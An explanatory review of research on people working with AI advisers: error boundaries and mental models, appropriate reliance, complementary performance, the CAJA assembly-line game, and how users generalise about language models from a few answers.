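# Human-AI teams: onboarding users, and model updates that break what they have learned

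## What a person has to learn about an AI that gives advice

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors get such advice on which patients are likely to return to hospital, and judges on which defendants are likely to reoffend. The person stays responsible for the decision and can ignore the advice. How well this works depends on how good the person and the AI each are, and on whether the person can tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

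### The decision cycle

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes deciding with an AI's advice as a cycle that repeats with every case. An input arrives, the AI recommends an action that may be wrong, and the person accepts or overrides the recommendation. The outcome then comes in, with a reward that depends on what the person did, what the best action would have been, and costs such as the time spent. The field calls the person and the AI together a "team", and the team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all rounds.

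Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special outpatient programme. The programme is expensive, so it should go to patients who would otherwise end up back in hospital. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) reads the patient's record and recommends yes or no. The doctor may know things the record lacks, such as whether the patient takes his medication. The classifier may have recent test results the doctor has not looked at.

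The doctor learns from the last step of the cycle, when she sees the outcome. If she accepts a recommendation and it turns out badly, she can be warier the next time a similar patient comes in. Real users mostly get slower and less clear feedback than the four-step cycle suggests. The outcome appears at once in a laboratory, but in a hospital it takes weeks, and sometimes the doctor never finds out whether the recommendation was right. If a patient enters the programme and stays well, nobody can tell whether the programme prevented a readmission or the patient never needed it.

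### Error boundaries and mental models

The doctor is trying to learn the classifier's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. Formally, the error boundary is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and the model's output $h(x)$ and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. People easily confuse it with the *decision boundary*, which separates inputs that get different predictions.

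In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a classifier errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else. Its decision boundary separates the patients it labels high-risk from those it labels low-risk, while its error boundary separates the young patients with low blood pressure from everyone else. A patient can be far inside the low-risk region, where the classifier's confidence is very high, and still be misclassified. So a doctor could understand well how the classifier weighs age and blood pressure without knowing where it fails.

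Her *mental model* is her working belief about which inputs the AI will get right and which it will get wrong. In its simplest form, it is the same true-or-false function as the error boundary, except that it uses only the features she can see. A richer version would hold probabilities and take account of the AI's stated confidence. Either version is likely to be inaccurate, because she has seen a limited number of cases and remembers only some of them. Part of the boundary may also depend on information she cannot see. If the classifier goes wrong because of a laboratory value that is not on her screen, it will give good advice about one patient and bad advice about another who looks identical to her, and its failures will seem random.

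A doctor uses her mental model of the AI to decide what to do with its advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is following it when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is overriding it when it is right. A doctor who has noticed no problem with the classifier's advice on young patients will accept its bad advice on those with low blood pressure. Another doctor, who followed bad advice twice and concluded that the classifier is unreliable for all young patients, will reject its good advice on those with normal blood pressure.

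### Where the question came from

This problem arose with automation in cockpits and factories long before it arose with classifiers in hospitals. Lee and See open their review, *Trust in automation* (2004), with the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane, and with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. They contrast these cases with paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it guides. They call for specific trust, the kind the doctor needs, which is attached to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole.

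The idea of a mental model has a separate history in cognitive psychology. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) describes people Norman watched using pocket calculators. Their models were incomplete and unstable, but good enough for them to use the calculators. They pressed the clear button several times on calculators that did not need clearing, because one rule for all calculators is easier to remember than a rule for each. Those who had used several similar calculators mixed up the features, and software that changes from one version to the next could cause similar confusion.

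Starting in 2019, Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar, Walter Lasecki, Daniel Weld and Eric Horvitz combined the two lines of research. They defined the user's mental model narrowly, as a belief about the AI's error boundary, and studied how people form that belief in a game set on an assembly line. Their companion paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), examines what happens to the belief when a developer replaces the AI.

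### Better than the person, or better than both

There are two ways to say that the advice helped, and people often run them together. *Augmentation* means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. *Complementary performance* means that the two together do better than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the second condition in terms of loss, meaning any measure of error over a set of cases:

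$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

Augmentation requires only that $L_{\text{team}} < L_{\text{person}}$. Several papers, including *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), call complementary performance "synergy".

AI advice can make people much more accurate and still leave them well short of the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier experiments that had reported gains from AI advice. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so if the only goal was to catch fake reviews, it would have been better to use the AI without people.

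Augmentation is still the right measure where the law or professional ethics forbids a machine to decide alone, because the alternative to the team is then an unaided person. If the AI could do the job alone, a team that performs worse than the AI needs some other justification.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a doctor and a classifier each judge the same 100 patients, yes or no, without consulting each other. Each is wrong about 20 patients, including 5 that both get wrong. So only the doctor is wrong about 15 patients, only the classifier is wrong about another 15, and both are right about the remaining 65.

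Suppose the doctor now sees the classifier's answers and keeps her own whenever they agree. The advice can then change the result only for the 30 patients on whom they disagree. If she always knew whom to believe, she would get all 30 right and finish with 95. If she had no idea and tossed a coin each time, she would get about 15 right and finish with about 80, the same as she or the classifier would score alone. Where she finishes between 80 and 95 depends on how well she knows the classifier's error boundary and her own.

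Because the doctor and the classifier are equally accurate here, any augmentation is also complementary performance. If the classifier instead erred on only 10 patients, with 5 of those errors still shared with the doctor, the two would disagree on 20 patients, and the coin would give about 85 right answers. That would be augmentation, since it is more than the doctor's 80, but not complementary performance, since the classifier alone would get 90.

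Real numbers can closely resemble the first example. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies, including one in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. The radiologists gave one answer before seeing the advice and a final answer afterwards. Unlike the cycle above, where the recommendation comes first, this order has the advantage of recording their unaided judgement.

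| First answers | Invented example (100 patients) | Knee scans (1,548 decisions) | Knee scans: final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 958 | 947 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 223 | 202 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 284 | 46 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 83 | 1 |

The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them gave it would have resulted in about 95% accuracy. The final answers were right 77% of the time.

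In the 507 decisions where radiologist and AI disagreed, the final answer was right 248 times, slightly under half and about what choosing between the two answers by coin toss would give. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of the 507. In the 284 cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer only 46 times. The problem was mostly under-reliance, whereas people who write about AI advice tend to worry about over-reliance. Having to commit to an answer first may have made the radiologists hold on to it.

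Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, prefers a stricter standard for high-stakes work, which compares the team with the best answer available on each case instead of the best single partner over all cases. In the invented example, this raises the standard from 80 to 95, and a doctor who always chooses correctly between her own answer and the classifier's only equals it. To beat it, she would have to correctly reject an answer that she and the classifier had both reached. The radiologists did this once in 83 chances. The stricter standard is useful for measuring how far a team falls short of the best use of its members' answers. The looser one seems better for deciding whether to have a team at all, because a hospital can choose between the doctor, the classifier and the pair, but it has no option that guarantees the best available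 answer on every case.

Complementary performance is also a limited measure under either definition. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it is relative, so a bad doctor and a bad classifier can achieve it and still make many mistakes. It doesn't account for the time and effort the gain took. Researchers can compute it only once they know the true answers, so it can't help a doctor while she is seeing a patient. They add that researchers have a poor understanding of how stable it is when the AI changes or the person learns.

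### Why the AI's own accuracy does not settle it

Developers mostly report how accurate a model is by itself. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, criticize AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, for the same reason. Solo accuracy still matters, because a doctor who accepts every recommendation will be exactly as accurate as the classifier. If the classifier is right on 99 patients out of 100, she can improve the result for only one.

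Accuracy measures only how many errors the classifier makes, but the team's result also depends on which patients it gets wrong. The classifier and the doctor might each be wrong about 20 patients in 100. If those are the same 20 patients, the team gets only 80 right, even if the doctor always knows when to trust the classifier. If the two have no errors in common, a doctor with that knowledge gets all 100 right.

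Whether the person can learn the pattern of errors matters just as much. If a system's twenty errors all fall on young patients with low blood pressure, a doctor can learn them as one rule. But if she sees no pattern in them, she is close to guessing when to trust the system, however long she works with it. In their 2019 experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that equally accurate systems led to different team performance, depending on how simple and consistent the error boundary was and how many features described each case.

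Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining a doctor's and a classifier's probabilities into a yes or a no will in some situations do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it practically always defers to the same one. This holds even if both partners are calibrated, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They note that having one partner catch the other's obvious errors does come with a guarantee. To do this, the doctor has to know something about this classifier and this kind of patient, and she would have to check that knowledge again whenever the hospital installed a new version.

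## A game in which people learn when the AI is wrong

Bansal and colleagues built CAJA, a web game set on an assembly line, to study how people learn an error boundary without other factors affecting the result. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), they explain that studying experts at work would have given them little control over when the AI erred, and might mostly have measured how much experience each expert had. They used CAJA both for *Beyond Accuracy* and for their study of updates.

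### Marvin and the compute button

A box-like object comes down the line, and the player has to decide whether it is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. She then sees the result, her score changes and the next object arrives. She can see some of the object's features, such as its shape, colour and size, but not its contents. Marvin has access to all the features.

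The game draws the correct labels at random, so players can't learn to recognise a defective object. But Marvin's errors follow a rule that players can learn from the features they see. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

The compute button stands in for a person who does the job herself, perfectly but at the cost of her time. Pressing it earns nothing. Accepting Marvin's answer earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, a penalty the researchers set high to imitate high-stakes decisions. At the start Marvin is right about 80% of the objects, so a player who always accepts earns, on average,

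$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0 \text{ cents per object.}$$

She earns the same if she always computes. If she knows the error boundary, she accepts the 80% of answers that are right and computes the rest, earning $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ cents per object.

The same payoffs determine what she should do with any single object. If Marvin has a probability $p$ of being right about it, accepting earns her $4p - 16(1-p)$ cents on average, which is more than zero only when $p$ is above 0.8. Marvin's overall accuracy, the figure developers usually publish, is exactly 0.8. Knowing it doesn't help her decide which recommendations to accept, so she has to learn which objects Marvin gets wrong.

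### What makes errors easy or hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues expected three things to matter. One is *parsimony*, meaning how simply the error boundary can be stated. They write each boundary as conditions joined by "and" and "or". Each condition is a literal, and a group of literals that must all hold is a conjunction. "Young and low blood pressure" is one conjunction of two literals. A classifier that errs on young patients with low blood pressure and also on old patients with high blood pressure has a less parsimonious boundary, with two conjunctions of two literals each.

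*Stochasticity* is the degree to which the errors depart from the rule. A classifier that errs on every young patient with low blood pressure, and on nobody else, has a non-stochastic error boundary. If it gets 10% of those patients right, the boundary is more stochastic. This can happen because a developer chose a simpler classifier that misclassifies some cases near its decision boundary, or because the classifier uses information that the doctor can't see. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable from the hospital's data.

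*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more possible rules. If every feature has two values and a player knows that Marvin's errors depend on some pair of features, there are 12 possible rules with three features and 60 with six. An extra feature can therefore make a classifier more accurate while making its errors harder for people to learn.

### What the players learned

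The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. To remove people who were not really trying, they excluded the lowest-scoring quarter, which left about 19 per condition. Some of the excluded workers had probably tried and failed to learn the rule, so the published results likely make learning look easier than it was. Comparisons between conditions should be less distorted, since every condition lost its worst players.

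Players learned as the rounds went on, and their *simple regret* fell. Bansal and colleagues defined this as the difference between what a player earned in a round and what she would have earned if she had known Marvin's error boundary. Regret was larger in rounds where Marvin was wrong, which the researchers attributed to players not yet knowing when to override it. The payoffs also contribute to the larger regret, because accepting a wrong answer costs 16 cents while computing unnecessarily forgoes only 4.

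To test parsimony, the researchers compared a rule with one conjunction, such as "red and square", with a rule with two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Some features catch the eye more than others, so they gave different workers equivalent rules built from different features, such as "blue and circle" in place of "red and square". Workers scored higher with one conjunction than with two. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

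For a given number of visible features, and with a single conjunction, scores went up as the rule gained literals. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. But in a summary of their game studies elsewhere, they say that boundaries with fewer literals are easier to learn. Both findings could be true. "Small red circles" may take longer to work out than "small circles", but it covers fewer objects, so a player who hasn't worked it out may lose money less often. A team's score therefore depends on more than how well the person understands the AI.

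### One worker and the small circles

Bansal and colleagues describe one worker's choices round by round. She could see three features, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. Early on she accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle, and she then learned to override Marvin on small red circles. That rule was too narrow, and she accepted wrong answers about small blue circles several times before she learned to override those too. She then made another mistake on a small red circle. After that she seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant, and she made the best choice in every later round. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

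This was about the easiest case possible in the game, a single conjunction of two literals with no exceptions. The worker still needed dozens of rounds with immediate feedback.

Her first rule was what the researchers call an *over-fitted* mental model, one that misses some of the cases where the AI fails. An *over-generalised* model wrongly includes cases where the AI is reliable, as hers would have if she had decided that Marvin was wrong about all small objects. A person can also make both mistakes at once by generalising too early from the wrong feature.

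The two faults cause different problems. Suppose that 100 objects include 20 small circles (10 red and 10 blue) and 20 small squares, and that Marvin makes mistakes only on the small circles.

| What the player thinks Marvin gets wrong | Answers she accepts | Wrong answers among them | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | $0.00 |
| Small red circles | 90 | 10 | $1.60 |
| All small objects | 60 | 0 | $2.40 |
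| Small circles | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

With these payoffs it is better to be too suspicious than too trusting, but excessive suspicion may be harder to correct. The player with the over-fitted model loses 16 cents each time she meets a small blue circle, so she can tell that her rule is wrong. The player who distrusts all small objects never loses money, so she will discover her mistake only if she compares the computed answers with Marvin's recommendations and notices that Marvin was right about the small squares.

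### When the errors do not follow the rule exactly

To study stochasticity, the researchers varied how often Marvin erred on objects that fitted the rule and on objects that did not. In the one-sided conditions, Marvin was always right about objects that did not fit the rule and erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of those that did. In the two-sided condition, it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not.

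The share of workers who chose the best action rose over time to 100% in the one-sided conditions with exceptions, but stayed close to 50% in the two-sided condition. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find two-sided error boundaries very hard to learn.

The payoffs suggest another reason for the result. In the one-sided conditions, accepting an answer about an object outside the rule always earned 4 cents. In the two-sided condition it earned, on average,

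$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1 \text{ cent.}$$

A player who accepted 20 such answers could expect 17 gains and 3 losses, for a total of 20 cents. Accepting would have been the best choice all 20 times, yet each loss would have cancelled four gains. So the pattern was harder to see, and the workers had much less to gain from seeing it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. A smaller penalty would have helped. If a wrong answer had cost 4 cents instead of 16, accepting an answer outside the rule would have earned 2.8 cents on average.

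Exceptions also affected trust in the one-sided conditions. When Marvin erred on only 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, there were more rounds in which fewer than half the workers accepted a correct answer. The researchers treat this as a sign that stochastic errors make an AI harder to trust. But if those rounds involved objects that fitted the rule, the workers were being sensible, because accepting an answer that has a 30% chance of being right loses 10 cents on average in this game.

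### Advice for developers

Bansal and colleagues make four recommendations. Developers should build systems with parsimonious error boundaries and make the errors as regular as possible. They should also reduce the number of features where possible, dropping those that neither the machine nor the person needs and weighing how much each remaining feature improves the machine's accuracy against how much it reduces the accuracy of people's mental models. Finally, they should avoid updates that add errors where users have learned to trust the system, a recommendation based on the companion study in which Marvin changed halfway through the game.

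A developer choosing between two equally accurate models should therefore take the one whose errors are less stochastic. If that model is slightly less accurate, the developer should estimate how many more wrong answers people would accept from the other model and compare this with the difference in accuracy. The choice also depends on what help users have. The researchers suggest that people with a scratchpad that records the AI's errors as they appear might cope with a somewhat more complicated boundary.

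The recommendations can conflict. Bansal and colleagues point out that simplifying a boundary may make it more stochastic. Reducing the number of features can do the same, because errors that depend on a hidden feature look random to the user.

This advice is also much easier to follow in CAJA than with a real model. The researchers wrote Marvin's error rule themselves, whereas a developer who trains a classifier has to find out where it fails. The researchers acknowledge that developers still need training methods that produce simple and regular errors.

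### What changes outside the game

CAJA differs most from ordinary work in that its players have no skill of their own. Someone who knows the task can often tell from the case itself that a recommendation is wrong, even if she doesn't know when the AI tends to err. For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 58 people with such skill, all players of Stall Catchers. In this online game, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. After a practice round, the players judged 40 videos alone, then 40 with advice from a simulated AI and immediate feedback, and finally 40 with advice but no feedback.

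The researchers kept the AI's accuracy at 75% but varied the kind of error it made. Players were right 66% of the time alone and 73% of the time in the final stage, so the advice helped them, but they remained less accurate than the AI. Players of middling ability gained most when the AI reported too many stalls, improving from 70% to 80%. They were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could more easily reject the AI's false alarms.

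The nine best players were right 88% of the time alone and just as often with the AI's advice, so they must have rejected at least half of its wrong answers. People that skilled can reject wrong answers by watching the videos, even if they don't know when the AI tends to be wrong. CAJA makes this impossible, so it probably overstates how much a team's success depends on the person's mental model.

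CAJA also makes the person's job too easy, because a player who doubts Marvin can press a button that is never wrong. When a doctor doubts a classifier, she has to rely on her own judgement, so she needs to know when she is likely to be wrong.

CAJA also gives better feedback than most people ever get. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, of which people in an earlier test got only 47% right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, not knowing that the researchers had told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was either always right, right half the time or always wrong.

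When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, chatbots that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the last conversation, and chatbots that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants without feedback did not learn whether a chatbot was generally right, which is much simpler than learning its error boundary.

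CAJA gives participants feedback, which few experiments do, so it shows what people can learn under good conditions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 studies of people working with AI and finds that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answers. It cites another survey in which only 6 of 124 studies did. In the three studies for which the team had data on every trial, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

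Finally, each of Marvin's error rules could be stated in a short phrase. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier experiment, used a real model whose errors nobody had planted. The model answered questions about photographs and had recognisable tendencies, such as answering "2" when asked how many of something there were, or naming the most prominent colour in the picture when asked the colour of a small object. Participants saw the same question with 100 different photographs and predicted each time whether the model would answer correctly. Some received feedback on the first 50.

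On the remaining 50, participants without feedback were right about 63% of the time, and those with feedback did 13 percentage points better. Always predicting success would have been right 58% of the time. People can therefore learn something about a real model's failures from 50 examples, but they remained far from the perfect choices that players eventually made in CAJA's easier conditions. The groups were very small, with 28 people across this test and a related one. Limiting each person to one question also made the patterns easier to spot than they would be in normal use.

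People can use a simple rule in a complicated task once they know it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which the researchers had planted failures in the AI. In one version, the AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the AI better knew when to switch it on and found ways around its weaknesses. A player who had worked out this rule could prevent the failure by moving her own units to draw the enemy out of the corner. CAJA players can't do this kind of thing because they have no influence over which object comes next.

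Researchers know less about AI systems that produce text or pictures instead of a yes or no. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

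The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. The pattern was easy to see in both cases, and Anthis and colleagues think this may be why people did not mind failures on simple diagrams more than failures on complex ones. They propose varying how easy the pattern is to learn, as Bansal and colleagues did with Marvin in 2019.

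## What people expect of a language model after seeing some of its answers

CAJA players judge one kind of advice about one kind of object. People who use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can ask for whatever they choose, such as help correcting an essay, planning a holiday or understanding a blood test. Nobody tries every kind of question first, so users guess from a few answers how the model will do on everything else.

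People tend to start with high expectations. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, which was either another person or an AI. Those who never learned the real scores thought, on average, that another person would beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI by 3.0. Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less across types of problem.

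### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing one answer from a language model changes what people expect of its other answers. They define the *human generalization function*, $b(x \mid x', f)$, as the probability that a person who has seen model $f$'s answer to question $x'$ assigns to $f$ answering a different question $x$ correctly. The function represents a person's mental model as a set of probabilities and a rule for revising them.

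To measure it, the researchers showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. They then showed them how a model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers did not name any model. They took the questions from two standard tests that together cover 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. They repeated this over seven rounds and collected 18,972 examples.

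BERT's predictions became fairly good, reaching an AUC of 0.81. AUC here is the chance that BERT ranks a pair that changed people's minds above a pair that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A simpler predictor that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. People must generalise in a fairly regular way for BERT to have learned to predict these changes from the text of the questions.

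BERT predicts that people are more likely to change their minds about a language model after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). It also predicts that a mistake in chemistry will make them doubt the model on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom won't affect what they expect in arithmetic. In its predictions, getting an easy question about colours right hardly changes how people expect the model to do on hard chemistry, but getting it wrong probably does. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

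This is a sensible way to judge people, since someone who can't do easy problems can rarely do hard ones. It seems to work less well for language models. In a small side experiment with chemistry and logic questions, participants' confidence better predicted whether another person would answer correctly than whether a language model would. Llama-2, one of the models in the main study, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of the players in one football puzzle but not in another that was almost identical.

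### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question. After trying A, a user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, so she asks it only arithmetic questions and always gets right answers. After trying B, she concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she divides her questions equally among the three subjects, a third of B's answers will be wrong.

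A benchmark would not reveal this, because it gives every model the same questions. In use, a model's accuracy is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)),$$

where $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the user's questions that are question $x$. That share depends on what she believes the model can do. Vafa and colleagues prove that when one imperfect model is at least as good as another on every question, there is always some pattern of use in which the weaker one does better, provided it gets at least one question right. Their proof imagines a user who asks the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, so it establishes that the reversal is possible and says nothing about how common it is.

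They then looked for evidence of it in eight real models. For random pairs of questions, they checked each model's answers and used BERT to estimate what people would believe. They scored each belief $b$ as

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the doubt. A given $\alpha$ suits a user who relies on the model only when she thinks its chance of being right is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The payoffs in CAJA, where a wrong answer cost four times what a right one earned, correspond to $\alpha = 4$ and a threshold of 80%. Vafa and colleagues divided the total by its maximum, so that all scores fall between 0 and 1.

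| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. A more capable model gives more right answers, which raise people's expectations in general, including on questions it gets wrong.

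The calculus example is more convincing than these numbers. The scores at 99% imply that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. Someone who required 99% confidence would therefore not use either model, but the formula scores only what she believes, not whether she would use the model. At high thresholds, dividing by the maximum also removes nearly all the effect of how many mistakes a model makes. GPT-4 makes far fewer than Alpaca, so a user who trusted both too much would probably still come to less harm with GPT-4.

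### Thirty answers instead of one

Participants in Vafa and colleagues' study saw one answer before revising their belief, and the researchers expected people to generalise differently as they got to know language models. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people 30 questions each, ten on grammar, ten on travel plans and ten about pictures, in varying order. Their "AI" was a script that was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

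Participants' expectations carried over from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a participant's rating at the end of one task went with an additional 3 to 4 points at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because the assistant was the same and its work on one task was reasonable, if weak, evidence about another. In this experiment that evidence was misleading, because participants who went straight from the pictures to grammar had just seen the AI do very well at something else.

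Within each task, ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen five answers. If the next answer is right, her new estimate should be

$$\frac{5 \times 0.6 + 1}{5 + 1} \approx 67\%.$$

Moving half as far would take her to about 63%. Biswas and colleagues worked out how firmly people held their beliefs by asking them, before each task, what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one.

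Participants let the AI answer more often when they believed it was more accurate. Among participants with the same beliefs about the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often.

An average change of half the correct size could mean that people always move halfway, or that they sometimes move the whole way and sometimes don't move at all. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same researchers reanalysed all 7,200 ratings and found that 67.3% were identical to the participant's previous rating. The average change was 0.49 of what Bayes' rule prescribes across all ratings, but 0.95 across those that changed. Participants were more likely to change their rating when the result was further from what they had expected.

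The 0.95 leaves out every occasion on which participants did not react, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. A participant who lets several small changes of mind build up before moving the slider will also appear to make one large, sensible revision. An unchanged rating does not prove that she learned nothing, because she may have rounded her answer or grown tired of giving ratings.

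The analysis classifies ratings, not people, by whether they changed. Many participants whose ratings stayed the same in one task revised them in another, and neither their confidence nor their knowledge of AI predicted who would do so. A few never changed a rating in all 30 rounds, although they saw results just as surprising as everyone else did. Their ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. The other participants began about as far off but finished 21 points away.

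### Judging the answer on the screen

If users could tell whether an answer was right by reading it, they might not need good expectations of the model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this. Participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers calculated the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see, from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and compared it with the participants' estimates.

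The participants were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, was between 0.59 and 0.60 for people and between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models' own confidence. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes.

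Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only about half right. People used to better answers would have guessed too high, and the overestimate may therefore be smaller in ordinary use. The overestimate doesn't explain the poor AUC, because a person can expect too much of a model overall and still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

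### Why current models are hard to learn

The models in these experiments made many mistakes. The best models at the end of 2026 make far fewer on questions that people find easy, which helps users but makes the remaining errors harder to learn. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. At 97%, a user who asks 20 such questions has a better than even chance of seeing no errors. In CAJA, where Marvin was wrong about one object in five, the chance of 20 right answers in a row was about 1%.

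A single right answer is also poor evidence that the model will answer the same question correctly tomorrow. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* come in sets of four close variants, and the researchers asked each one repeatedly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and variants, the top five averaged only 86%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. For the user, these errors are like the stochastic ones in CAJA, which players found hard to learn.

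Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks. But they also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd, and users are least likely to check the answers to such questions. The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to whether a model will fail at it. *Humanity's First Exam* contrasts the failures with a gold-medal performance in the finals of an international programming contest and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. People who generalize as Vafa and colleagues' participants did would not expect a model to miscount mugs if it can do those things.

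The failures have some pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people can easily answer, also found models consistently weak at visual perception. A user could learn to check what a model tells her about a picture. This rule would be useful but rough, because the best models are right about most pictures and sometimes wrong about text.

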